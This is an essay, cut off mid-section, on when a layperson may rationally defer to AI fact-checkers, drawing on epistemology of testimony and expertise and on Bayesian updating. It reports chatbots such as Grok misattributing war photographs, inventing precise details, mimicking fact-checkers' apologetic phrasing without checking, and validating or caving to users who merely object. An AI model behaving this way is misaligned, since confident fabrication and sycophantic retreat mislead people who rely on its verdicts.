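# When It Is Rational for a Layperson to Defer to an AI Fact-Checker

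## The problem of knowing which expert to trust, and what AI fact-checkers are

An AI fact-checker is any AI system that someone asks whether a factual claim is true, even if its makers didn't build it for fact-checking. It gives a verdict that the claim is true, false, misleading or undecided. The people who ask are usually novices on the question, meaning they don't know enough about the subject to judge the claim themselves. They have to choose whether to defer, which means believing the verdict because the AI gave it. Philosophers have long studied the same choice about doctors, scientists and eyewitnesses.

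On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and video of crowds in front of the ruined building spread on the social network X. A viewer in another country who has never heard of Minab, but knows that war footage is often fake, might ask Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, whether the video is real. Grok told users that the video had nothing to do with Minab and showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, as the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh reported in *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*. The answer was wrong, and journalists at the German broadcaster DW confirmed in *Fact check* (2026) that the footage was authentic and that video from the Peshawar attack looks entirely different.

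Much the same happened days later with photographs of freshly dug graves for the victims. Some users got the answer from Grok that the graves were in Jakarta, and others got a different explanation. Reporters at the Indian fact-checking site Alt News matched the burial site to the Minab cemetery on Google Maps. Asking other people on X would not necessarily have helped, since an Indian lawyer with a large following posted that the picture came from Indonesia during Covid, and the post got more than 600,000 views.

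The person who believed Grok when it was wrong may still have been rational, just as a patient can reasonably believe a good doctor who turns out to be mistaken. It depends on what reasons the person had to trust Grok at the time, and philosophers disagree about how strong those reasons must be.

### Whether a hearer needs evidence about the source

Philosophers call a source's report testimony when it serves as a reason to believe what the source says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a vulnerability problem, in which the hearer has not checked the report and depends on a speaker who may be lying, mistaken or unclear. One tradition, going back to David Hume, holds that the hearer therefore needs positive evidence that the speaker is reliable. The other, going back to Thomas Reid, holds that the hearer is entitled to believe what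 people say until something counts against it.

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* by observing that everyone lacks most of the evidence for what they believe. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt, but he has the evidence for neither. He defends such beliefs by arguing that a layperson can have good reason to think that an expert has good reason to think the claim true. He argues that this is so even if the layperson has not done the inquiry, could not do it, cannot assess the expert's evidence and perhaps cannot understand it. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, so a layperson ought usually to defer where experts exist. Hardwig allows exceptions when the expert has a stake in the outcome, acts in bad faith or is under pressure from colleagues.

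He adds that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. This matters for AI because a user may believe a chatbot that relied on a web page that repeated a rumour. Each source may look respectable even though nobody in the chain has the evidence.

In a later paper Hardwig called this kind of trust "at least partially blind". The philosopher Alvin Goldman objects in *Experts* (2001) that if the trust is blind, it seems that laypeople cannot be rationally justified in trusting experts at all, even if they somehow gain knowledge that way. He finds a milder defence of blind trust in Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who both side with Reid. Burge's Acceptance Principle entitles a person to accept whatever they understand and someone presents to them as true, unless there is a stronger reason not to. Burge does not base the principle on experience of how often speakers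 are right. Foley likewise thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us when we have no special information about their reliability. He calls this fundamental authority, as opposed to the derivative authority a source has when the hearer knows something about its abilities or its access to the facts.

Goldman replies that what a hearer learns about a speaker can strengthen or destroy the default entitlement, which he does not try to refute. If someone on the street states a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it obviously matters whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old child. Similarly, if you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars, you may well be entitled to believe the descriptions, but you lose that entitlement if you open your eyes and see that the speaker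 is blindfolded.

Both examples carry over to Grok. In August 2025, half a year before the Minab strike, a user tagged Grok under a photograph of a girl begging for food in Gaza. Grok answered that it showed a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014, which DW reported at the time was false. The error was almost the same as the Minab one, since both assigned a current war photograph to an older atrocity in another country. Someone who knew about the Gaza error therefore had a reason to doubt the Peshawar answer, while someone who didn't could more easily defend trusting it by default. The blindfold example applies because a chatbot given only a link to a post may never receive the picture itself.

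It is unclear whether the default should extend to chatbots at all. Goldman tentatively suggests that children get good early evidence for trusting speech, because they can see that an adult talking about the cat is looking at the cat. Nobody has grown up with such evidence about language models. On Hume's side, the user needs a track record, or something like it, before believing any of a chatbot's output. On Reid's side, the user may start by trusting the chatbot, but reports of failures like these quickly weaken that trust. In practice, the user needs much the same information on either view.

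### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Default principles do not help when two sources contradict each other, since nobody can be entitled to believe both. Goldman considers a novice faced with two putative experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject that they would rely on, and will not have time to become an expert before having to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

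Goldman's definition of an expert is "veritistic", meaning that it is based on truth. Experts in a domain hold more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people do, fewer false ones, or both. They must also possess a substantial body of truths about the domain, because doing slightly better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Finally, they need the skill to apply this knowledge to new questions, which can include knowing how to get the answer from an external data bank. Goldman distinguishes this from reputational expertise, which is being thought an expert, and a person can have either without the other.

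In *Experts*, the philosopher Thomas Grundmann argues that the "and/or" in the definition causes problems. Someone who suspends judgment on nearly everything has very few false beliefs and is no expert, while a working expert may have more false beliefs than people who never think about the subject. Requiring the ability to form many beliefs reliably would fix this, but Grundmann considers another case fatal to the definition. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but he has a close friend, Andrew, who is a world-famous mathematician and immediately answers any question Max asks. Max therefore has many mathematical beliefs, almost all of them true, and is still not a mathematician.

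A chatbot that finds a fact-checking article and restates it is in roughly Max's position. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them, and again afterwards. Some answers that were wrong the first time were right the second, often with a citation of the article. By Grundmann's standard, a chatbot that does this is only passing an answer along. Goldman's allowance for external data banks gives it a better claim to expertise, at least if the searching takes some skill. For the novice, whether the chatbot counts as an expert matters less than whether it had a competent source, as Max had in Andrew. A chatbot that relays answers can be an excellent source on a claim that somebody competent has already investigated, but if the claim is two hours old, nobody competent may have investigated it yet.

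Much of what an expert says is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell from their own position whether it is true. Statements that the novice can check are exoteric. Goldman insists that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to a position. The statement that an eclipse will be visible in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130 is esoteric for nearly everybody now, but anyone on the street there that day will be able to check it. The location of the Minab graves was esoteric to a person scrolling through X on 3 March. Once Alt News had set the photograph beside the map, a reader could compare the two.

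Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between the experts, and does not claim that the list is complete:

1. Arguments: the novice can look at how each expert supports their own view and deals with the other's objections.
2. Agreement: the novice can ask how many other experts take each side, which counts for something only if those others are not merely repeating one another.
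3. Appraisals: people in a position to judge expertise may have rated the two, and academic degrees and professional accreditation are ratings of this kind.
4. Interests and biases: one expert may have a reason to lie, or a stake that bends their judgment without their noticing.
5. Track record: the novice can find out how often each expert has been right on questions whose answers later became exoteric.

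Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best of the criteria novices can use to decide whom to trust. It also most plainly gets around the novice's ignorance, since a person who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see that an astronomer did. Critics doubt that ordinary people can use such criteria, and Goldman himself calls the situation of novices "often daunting".

### The forms an AI fact-checker takes

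The most familiar form of AI fact-checker is a general chatbot with web search, such as ChatGPT or Gemini. The user enters a claim in a private chat and can ask follow-up questions.

A second form is a bot that users tag in a reply to somebody else's post, usually to ask something like "is this true?". X has offered this with Grok since March 2025, according to Michigan Public (2025), and researchers at the Digital Forensic Research Lab soon analysed over 100,000 posts in which users tagged it about a single war. The news-rating company NewsGuard notes that people use the AI company Perplexity's account on X in the same way. The verdicts are public, and many users repeated the wrong answer about the girl in Gaza and dismissed the photograph as a lie, so a good number of people accepted a verdict without having asked for it or seen how the question was worded.

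Search engines now also show an AI-written summary above their results, so someone who searches for a claim gets something like a verdict on it without having decided to consult an AI. The last form is the debunking dialogue, a conversation in which an AI argues against a false belief that the user holds. Unlike with the other forms, whoever sets up the conversation has usually decided beforehand which side the AI will argue.

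### How a verdict comes about, and where errors enter

Behind most of these forms is a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations of whatever text it receives. With search attached, it reaches a verdict roughly like this:

1. The user's question goes in, together with whatever comes along with it: the text of a post, an image, sometimes only a link.
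2. The model either writes search queries or goes straight to an answer. Without a search, the answer rests on what the model retained from its training data, which stop at some date.
3. A search engine returns pages, and the software places passages from them in the model's input beside the question.
4. The model writes the answer a small piece at a time. The question, the passages and its training all affect which piece comes next.
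5. The app displays the text, often with links to some of the pages.

The wording of a question can lead an AI fact-checker into error before it searches for anything. Factnameh describes an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. When asked about it in English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date, but when asked in Arabic, it connected the video with Gaza. Alex Mahadevan, who directs the media-literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He advises asking for a description of what is visible instead of asking "Is this real?"

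In Full Fact's trial, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, while another Gemini model dismissed genuine footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated. Because chatbots can make both kinds of error, a user cannot correct for them by assuming that chatbots always accept too much or always reject too much.

An AI fact-checker's search can also fail. On a breaking story, when people most want to ask, it may find nothing useful because nobody has done the checking yet. It can also find bad pages. One Gemini model correctly told Full Fact that there were no reports of Prince William challenging the Mayor of London, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Even good sources don't guarantee a good answer. Grok draws on Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections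 on X, and the Digital Forensic Research Lab found that this made its answers more consistent, though it still gave contradictory answers.

The writing step adds errors too, and these are perhaps the hardest for a novice to notice because they come with detail. ChatGPT said that a video of a fire in Glasgow matched footage from a named Israeli outlet, and it gave an exact date and a street in Tel Aviv. After Full Fact published a correction about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok dropped its original mistake but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. An academic interviewed for AAP FactCheck's *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* suspects that Grok may be reproducing the stock phrases of fact-checking organisations without verifying anything. The false answer about the Gaza photograph fits that suspicion, since it ended with an expression of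 regret for "recent misattributions". People associate such phrases with careful work, but a model can produce them without having checked anything.

### What is different when the expert is an AI

Goldman's novice knows that there is a dispute, but someone who asks a single chatbot sees only one answer, with no rival to object. In September 2026 an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online. Grok repeatedly identified it as authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that the evidence was insufficient, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026). A user who consulted all four would have known to be careful. A user who consulted only Grok or only ChatGPT would have had no sign that anything was in doubt, even though ChatGPT's answer was right. The lack of a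 rival most weakens the first kind of evidence on Goldman's list, because a novice judges arguments largely by how they stand up to an opponent.

Chatbots also lack the formal credentials that human fact-checkers can have. AAP FactCheck, for instance, is an accredited member of the International Fact-Checking Network. No equivalent body accredits chatbots, and Full Fact, which is developing its own benchmark, complains that no independent public-interest mechanism exists to evaluate them systematically. Chatbots have plenty of reputation, but Goldman carefully distinguished reputation from expertise.

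An AI fact-checker's track record is harder to rely on than a doctor's, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without notice while keeping the same name and icon. Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in the apps, so it tested three Gemini models through Google's developer channel. Google objected that the models were out of date and that most people do not use AI this way. OpenAI made a similar complaint about the developer channel, and added that Full Fact had supplied links to posts rather than the images. These are fair objections to treating the trial as a measure of what consumers see, but they also make it harder for the companies to cite past successes, which would be equally weak evidence about today's product. Google reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them later. By then, though,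 many of Full Fact's articles must have been online for the search to find, so the retest is weak evidence of how Gemini would have done on the day each claim appeared.

Finally, an AI fact-checker comes from a company that wants people to keep using it and may have political or commercial preferences about its answers. Elon Musk, for example, controls both the company that makes Grok and the platform whose posts users ask it to judge. Goldman illustrates the same problem among human experts with a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Hardwig observed that suspicions of bias matter more for laypeople than for experts, who can detect a colleague's bias by testing the arguments on their merits. A novice can usually find out who owns a chatbot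 in a minute or so, but has no comparable way to find out whether the ownership affected a particular answer.

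## Can an AI be an authority, and should its verdict replace your own reasons?

When a doctor says a lump is harmless, most patients let the doctor settle the question rather than treat the opinion as one consideration among several. Philosophers call a source that deserves this treatment an epistemic authority. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether an AI can be one and, if so, whether its users should set their own reasons aside.

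Lange follows the philosopher Christoph Jäger in defining authority as a relation between a source and a particular person. The source must be much better placed than the person to find the truth on some subject, and must be able and prepared to help. The person must also correctly believe that the source meets these conditions. A pharmacist can be an authority for a customer without being one for a professor of pharmacology. Expertise also has an absolute threshold, so a source can be an authority for some people without being an expert. Max, who only passes on his mathematician friend's answers, is arguably an authority for anyone who has no such friend, and a chatbot that relays the work of fact-checkers could be one in the same way.

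### The argument that a language model neither knows nor understands

*No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) presents the main argument against treating language models as authorities, which it takes from the philosopher Rico Hauswald's discussion earlier that year. According to the argument, an authority on a subject knows or understands much more about it than novices do. Knowing and understanding both require mental states such as belief, which language models lack, so they cannot be authorities.

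Many researchers accept the premise that language models have no beliefs. Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describe the models as graphs of transitions between pieces of language, which form no beliefs and no models of the world. They worry that plausible wording then replaces judgment and gives people a feeling of knowing. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an intermediate position, Yildirim and Paul's proposal that models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections good enough for useful predictions. A few philosophers think present-day AIs may have real mental states, so the premise is not settled.

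The other premise, that authority requires knowledge or understanding, is easier to attack. Grundmann's example is the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who grasped the correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs. Grundmann thinks that Ramanujan lacked understanding, but that lay mathematicians should clearly defer to him anyway because he was extremely reliable. The example only partly supports treating a language model as an authority, since Ramanujan did at least believe his results.

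Hauswald tries to show that chatbots can be authorities. He notices that people's relationships with chatbots have much the same structure as their relationships with human authorities, and he sees three ways to respond: deny that chatbots are authorities, grant them mental states, or change the definition of an authority. He chooses the third. On his account, a user defers to a language model by treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of the truth to adopt the belief they suggest. The outputs have to be reliably related to the truth, but the model doesn't have to believe them.

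Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of authority is far too broad. A tree's rings reliably indicate its age, so the definition would make them an epistemic authority on it. Bell concludes that Hauswald has reduced authority to mere reliability. That seems right, but it's a more serious problem for the theory than for the layperson, who can count the rings and believe the result whether or not the rings count as an authority. Someone who accepts Hauswald's definition still needs evidence that a particular chatbot is reliable.

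One of Mizrahi's two further arguments against Hauswald is that language models are bullshit machines and so don't deserve epistemic respect. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean talk produced without regard for whether it is true. The argument is incomplete, since a thermometer has no regard for the truth either, and people rightly trust it because its construction makes the reading follow the temperature. Training and web search might similarly make a chatbot's answers follow the facts, but only measurement can show how well they do so.

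Mizrahi's other argument is that language models cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Sparrow and colleagues (2025) similarly hold in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief only where someone accepts responsibility for them. This is too strong if it means a source nobody answers for can never be accurate. But accountability does make it easier for novices to judge a source. A patient who knows a doctor could lose their licence has some reason to expect care, even without seeing the doctor's results. A person who asked Grok about the Minab video had much less of this assurance, and so needed more evidence of other kinds.

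In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems lack the relation to understanding and the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. But when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, they argue, the two can form a hybrid agent that is both an expert and an authority. A summary of the paper from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME) adds that an AI alone has at most weak authority in certain contexts. The proposal suits a radiologist who works with an image classifier, or a newsroom that uses a chatbot to search for old footage. It is less useful to a novice alone with a chatbot, who presumably can't supply the missing understanding but could defer to the newsroom.

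Much of this debate compares language models with an ideal expert, but human experts have biases and conflicts of interest too, and many laypeople can't reach one. Somebody who sees a rumour late on a Sunday night will probably have to choose between a chatbot, a relative's opinion and a guess. This is a good argument for testing chatbots against the sources people actually have, rather than ruling them out because they are AI, but it doesn't justify deferring to them before they have been tested. Lange mentions that some narrow AI systems have an advantage over humans because they don't get tired, but also that language models have their own quirks, such as changing their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered.

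### Listening to a speaker and reading an instrument

A person can believe that a fuel tank is half full because a friend says so or because the fuel gauge shows it. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) reviews what philosophers think justifies each kind of belief.

The amount of fuel causes the position of the gauge's needle, and the driver relies on that connection. Freiman discusses Ernest Sosa's view that people may trust their senses by default but need some rational basis for trusting an instrument. They usually get it by induction, as each correct reading supports relying on the next. So the evidence for trusting an instrument is its record, ideally with some idea of why its readings should match what it measures. A driver can have plenty of evidence that the gauge is reliable without knowing how it works.

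With the friend, Freiman finds that most philosophers also assume that the speaker intends to tell the hearer something and is answerable for its truth, and that the hearer can trust the speaker in a sense that goes beyond relying on them. The relevant evidence therefore includes whether the friend is honest, knows about cars, and has a motive to mislead. Freiman cites Elizabeth Fricker's view that automated announcements of train times are fake testimony, because they only sound like somebody making statements. Passengers are still right to believe most of them, since a railway company set them up and the trains generally come as announced.

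Freiman argues that chatbots fit neither category. They have no intentions and can't bear responsibility, but unlike a needle, they produce sentences about the world. He proposes a third category, technology-based belief. Bell replies that a new category doesn't help anyone decide when to believe a chatbot. He recommends reasoning about a chatbot as if it were a human speaker unless the differences matter to the question, and he thinks they mostly don't matter when choosing between two AIs. Track record, bias and agreement with others matter in human experts because they bear on whether the expert is likely to be right, and this is just as true of a source that has no beliefs. If Bell is right, most of Goldman's list also applies to AI.

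Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, is more pessimistic and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge to the strategies people use with familiar sources. The evidence supports him on at least one of these strategies, reading a speaker's manner. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models in 2,310 scripted scenarios in which a user asks a question, gets an answer and then disputes it. The models apologised in 33% of their replies to the challenge, but 59% of those apologetic replies also kept the original claim. Of all replies, 85% validated the user in some way and 65% kept the claim. When a person apologises after an objection, the hearer can usually take it as a sign that they have changed their mind, but it would be a mistake to read a chatbot's apology that way.

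The thermometer comparison has limits too. A thermometer measures one quantity over a marked range, while a chatbot will answer a question about almost anything, and the wording of the question can change the answer. *The Polite Liar* (2025) contrasts two sentences that a model might produce: "The capital of France is Paris" and "Your package arrives Tuesday", the second without access to any tracking data. A user can't tell from the grammar that the second is unsupported. Someone who treats a chatbot as an instrument therefore needs a record of its accuracy on the kind of question they are asking, since success on old health myths is weak evidence about a video posted an hour ago.

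Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that an AI's being an instrument need not rule out its being an expert. It seems safest for a novice to draw on both categories, asking Goldman's questions about experts but accepting only the kind of evidence that would justify trusting an instrument. The novice would then give no weight to an AI's friendly or contrite tone until someone had shown that such a tone correlates with accuracy.

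The dispute about understanding, then, probably shouldn't trouble a layperson who only wants to know whether a claim is true. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that a hearer can gain knowledge from a reliable statement that the speaker doesn't believe. The blogger rodney applies this to an AI that reports an error on line 47 of a program, where what matters is whether such reports are reliable.

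Understanding does matter indirectly, because people use it to predict how a source will do on questions it has never faced. A novice who doubts that the AI understands anything has less reason to expect its success to continue on such questions. Somebody also has to establish the facts that the AI transmits. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats language models as reliable transmitters that lack reflective justification of their own, and warns of what could be lost if people leave reflection to them. One user who defers does little harm, but if fact-checkers and reporters all deferred, the models would have less and less to transmit.

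### The case for replacing your reasons

If an AI qualifies as an authority on some question, the user may still have reasons of their own, such as a half-remembered article or a feeling that the photograph looks staged. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (Jäger 2016) describes Linda Zagzebski's preemption thesis, inspired by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, as the view that someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and let the authority's view replace all their earlier reasons on the question. Lange calls this thesis AI preemptionism when it is applied to AI.

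The main argument for preemption is that if a source is more reliable than you, any policy that sometimes departs from its answers will probably make you wrong more often. For example, suppose an AI is right on 90 out of 100 true-or-false questions, a novice's own guesses are right on 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the AI will be right on 36 of these and the novice on 6. A novice who overrules the AI in half of the disagreements, with no ability to tell which of them the AI got wrong, loses 18 correct answers and gains 3, ending up with 75 instead of 90.

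Those who favor weighing reasons can answer that this novice weighed them badly. A hunch that is right 60% of the time should never outweigh a source that is right 90% of the time, so a careful weigher would have kept all 90 correct answers. Now suppose that on 5 of the 100 questions the novice saw the event and is sure to be right, while the AI gets only 3 of those 5. A novice who overrules the AI only on these gets 92. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) supports the general point experimentally. Language models beat humans at predicting the results of neuroscience studies, but combining their judgments, weighted by confidence, improved the results further. However, those humans knew neuroscience, and the weights were set by a formula rather than by the humans themselves.

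Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited preemptionism and explain differently why laypeople should set their own reasons aside. They argue that an authority's belief typically gives the layperson reason to think that it results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. The authority's belief therefore acts as an undercutting defeater, which is a reason to stop relying on some evidence but not necessarily evidence for the opposite conclusion. For example, if you learn that a red lamp is shining on a wall, you should stop treating the wall's red appearance as a sign of red paint, although the paint may still be red. Similarly, a patient who worries about a mole because it is dark should stop relying on its darkness once a dermatologist has examined the mole and called it harmless, since continuing to do so would mean preferring the worse of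 two evaluations of the same fact.

### Lange's objections and his alternative

Lange thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is an AI. The first is uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, and a layperson may know something it missed. Users may assume that an AI with an impressive record and hidden workings has already taken their reasons into account, whereas a human expert's fallibility is easier to see.

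The second objection is that preemption entrenches misplaced trust. People who trust the wrong authorities need reasons of their own to stop trusting them, and preemption requires setting those reasons aside. Lackey, in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, raises a related worry about experts who exploit those who defer to them, since victims who have set their own reasons aside have little basis for objecting. Lange adds that an AI can be part of a system that chooses what its users see, which makes the corruption hard for them to notice. Grok's role on X comes close to this.

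Lange's remaining objection is that users lose their basis for noticing a failure. His example is a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features of the case it weighed most, and who then stops thinking through the case. The doctor gives up their own reasons and gets none from the AI. Jäger finds a similar problem even when the authority agrees with you. Someone who believes a theorem because they have followed the proof would have to replace that reason with the fact that the authority believes the theorem too.

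Lange's claim that AIs don't exhibit hesitation or self-doubt and give no accessible reasoning fits diagnostic systems better than today's chatbots, which hedge, apologise and explain themselves at length. The results from Alnasser and colleagues suggest a somewhat different danger: users see plenty of signs of doubt, but these have little to do with whether the answer is wrong.

In place of preemption Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which an AI's output is one strong reason to be combined with the user's others. He turns it into a procedure. The user should defer to a recognised authority by default, but withhold or revisit that deference if any of these conditions holds:

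1. Domain mismatch: the claim lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
2. Reliability undermining: there is evidence that the AI has a systematic bias or keeps making errors.
3. Conflicting authority: a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
4. Novel evidence: the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

This procedure is closer to preemption than it looks. The first three conditions concern the source, and a preemptionist can accept at least the first two. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann argues that laypeople shouldn't use their own domain-specific reasons, such as amateur theories about how a virus spreads, against an expert, but may use reasons that don't depend on the subject. He adds that a verdict's seeming outrageous isn't enough reason to reject it, since some outrageous expert judgments are true. The two views differ mainly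 on novel evidence. The procedure also assigns no weights, so a user whose evidence meets the fourth condition knows to stop deferring automatically, but not what to believe instead.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities. He requires at least sustained accuracy in the domain, continuing reliability checks, and a way for users to tell when not to defer. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. Better models can meet the accuracy requirement, but the other two also need someone to run the checks and publish the results.

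### A glass of brown water

Suppose a post in a neighbourhood group says the tap water has turned brown and is unsafe to drink. A resident fills a glass, and the water is brown. They ask an AI that is right about local services as often as an experienced official would be. The AI answers that the post is false, because the water company reports no problems and its latest tests met the standard.

The resident should go on believing that the water is brown. Lange's view supports this, since the glass is novel evidence. The simplest form of preemption wrongly requires the resident to replace what they can see with a verdict from a source that can't see the water.

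Whether the water is unsafe is harder to settle, and depends on what the tests covered. If the company took its samples this morning in response to complaints about the colour, the people who judged the water safe already had the resident's evidence and knew better how to interpret it. Sediment from old pipes often turns water brown, and a layperson can't tell it from something worse. A resident who weighed the alarming colour against the tests would probably give it far too much weight, so preemption is the better advice. If the samples are a month old, they provide no evidence about whatever changed the colour, and the resident should suspend judgment about safety and drink something else in the meantime.

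A preemptionist has a good reply about the colour, which is that authority is relative to a person and a subject. No AI is better placed than the resident to say what colour the water in the resident's glass is, so there was no authority to defer to on that point. The old samples aren't a problem for a preemptionist like Grundmann either, because noticing that a test came before the event takes no knowledge of water chemistry. But both replies require the novice to judge where the AI's authority ends, and a novice who is bad at weighing evidence may be bad at that too.

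Another reply, suggested by Constantin and Grundmann's account, is that the resident should set aside their own evidence only after the authority has evaluated it, so they can describe the water to the AI and defer to its second verdict. Lange recommends much the same thing. But some models back down when a user objects, even if the objection contains no evidence. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, the challenges were remarks like "That's completely false", and the models still softened their claim in 18% of replies and abandoned it in 15%. Abandonment ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.2 to 40% for a small DeepSeek model. The researchers tested the models without web search and didn't score whether the original answers were correct, so some retreats may have been improvements. Even so, a resident who types "you're wrong, my water is brown" can't tell whether the AI changed its verdict because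 of the water's colour or because the user objected. It would be better to start a new conversation and state the water's colour and the date it changed as plain facts in the question.

The preemptionist's best reply is that always deferring is a better policy for people who often misjudge their own evidence. Lange's fourth condition helps people who can recognise when they have evidence that the AI lacked, but many people who are wrong about something think they saw the proof themselves. In the earlier example, the novice gained 2 correct answers by overruling the AI on the 5 questions about things they had witnessed. In the other disagreements the AI was right about six times out of seven, so each time the novice mistakes a hunch for first-hand knowledge, they lose about 0.7 of a correct answer on average. Three such mistakes cancel the gain. A person who often makes them would get more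 answers right by deferring every time, even though they would sometimes have to disbelieve something they really saw.

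## How far a verdict should move you: the arithmetic

A novice who weighs an AI's verdict with other evidence, as Lange recommends, has to decide how much the verdict should count. Probability theory has a rule for this that uses three numbers. The first is how likely the novice thought it was, before asking the AI, that the claim was false. The second is the AI's hit rate, the share of false claims it calls false. The third is its false-alarm rate, the share of true claims it calls false.

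### The updating rule

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a claim is false are the chance that it is false divided by the chance that it is true, so a 50% suspicion means odds of 1 to 1, and a 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. When the AI answers "false":

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

If p is the starting suspicion, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the new odds are p/(1 − p) × h/f. The likelihood ratio, h/f, is how many times more likely the AI is to answer "false" when the claim is false than when it is true. Goldman uses the same kind of ratio to calculate how far an expert's opinion should move a hearer. If the AI is equally likely to answer "false" whether the claim is true or false, for instance because its training fixed the answer in advance, the ratio is 1 and the verdict should not move anyone.

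Suppose someone with a concert ticket hears that the band has cancelled. They ask an AI with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (illustrative figures), and it answers that the news is false. The likelihood ratio is 75/5, or 15. If the news came from an anonymous post that the ticket holder gave a 50% chance of being false, the verdict raises the odds that it is false from 1:1 to 15:1, a probability of about 94%. If the news came from a good local newspaper, the ticket holder might have given it only a 10% chance of being false. The same verdict then raises the odds from 1:9 to 15:9, a probability of about 63%.

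Out of 1,000 such newspaper reports, 100 are false, and the AI catches 75 of them. It also wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 true ones, so 45 of its 120 "false" verdicts are mistakes. Mistakes make up a larger share of these verdicts when the AI is looking for something rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if one post in 1,000 breaks a platform's rules, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections wrong.

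A verdict of "true" multiplies the odds that the claim is false by (1 − h)/(1 − f), assuming the AI always picks one of the two answers. In the example, that is 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26, which lowers a 50% suspicion to about 21%. For the ticket holder, a "true" from this AI is therefore weaker evidence than a "false", because the AI misses false claims more often than it rejects true ones.

### Why a single accuracy figure is not enough

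On an even mix of true and false claims, the AI in the example is right 85% of the time. An AI with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 25% is also right 85% of the time, but its likelihood ratio for "false" is only 3.8. A "false" verdict from this second AI would raise the 10% suspicion about the newspaper to 30% instead of 63%, so the ticket holder should still think the band has probably cancelled.

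Accuracy also changes with the mix of claims, even if the AI stays the same. *Toward a Safer Web* (2025) tested a system that combined Meta's Llama model with document retrieval on 5,000 false headlines and 2,000 true ones. It correctly identified 99.76% of the false headlines and 85.25% of the true ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. If only one headline in ten had been false, the same two rates would have produced 87% accuracy, and most of the system's "false" verdicts would have been wrong.

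The rates also have to match the kind of claim being checked. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models genuine news articles without letting them search. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the entertainment stories fake but only 12.1% of the hard news. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no meaningful gap. DeepSeek also caught only 51.3% of fake entertainment stories, so its "fake" verdict on an entertainment story had a likelihood ratio of about 3. Search might well improve these numbers, but a user would still need the rates for entertainment news to judge a verdict about it. Language matters too. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) warns that tests on English political claims may overstate how reliable the models are elsewhere.

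### When you and the AI disagree

Someone who has already worked out their own answer has to choose between it and the AI fact-checker's only when the two differ, so they can ask the simpler question of which is usually right in those cases.

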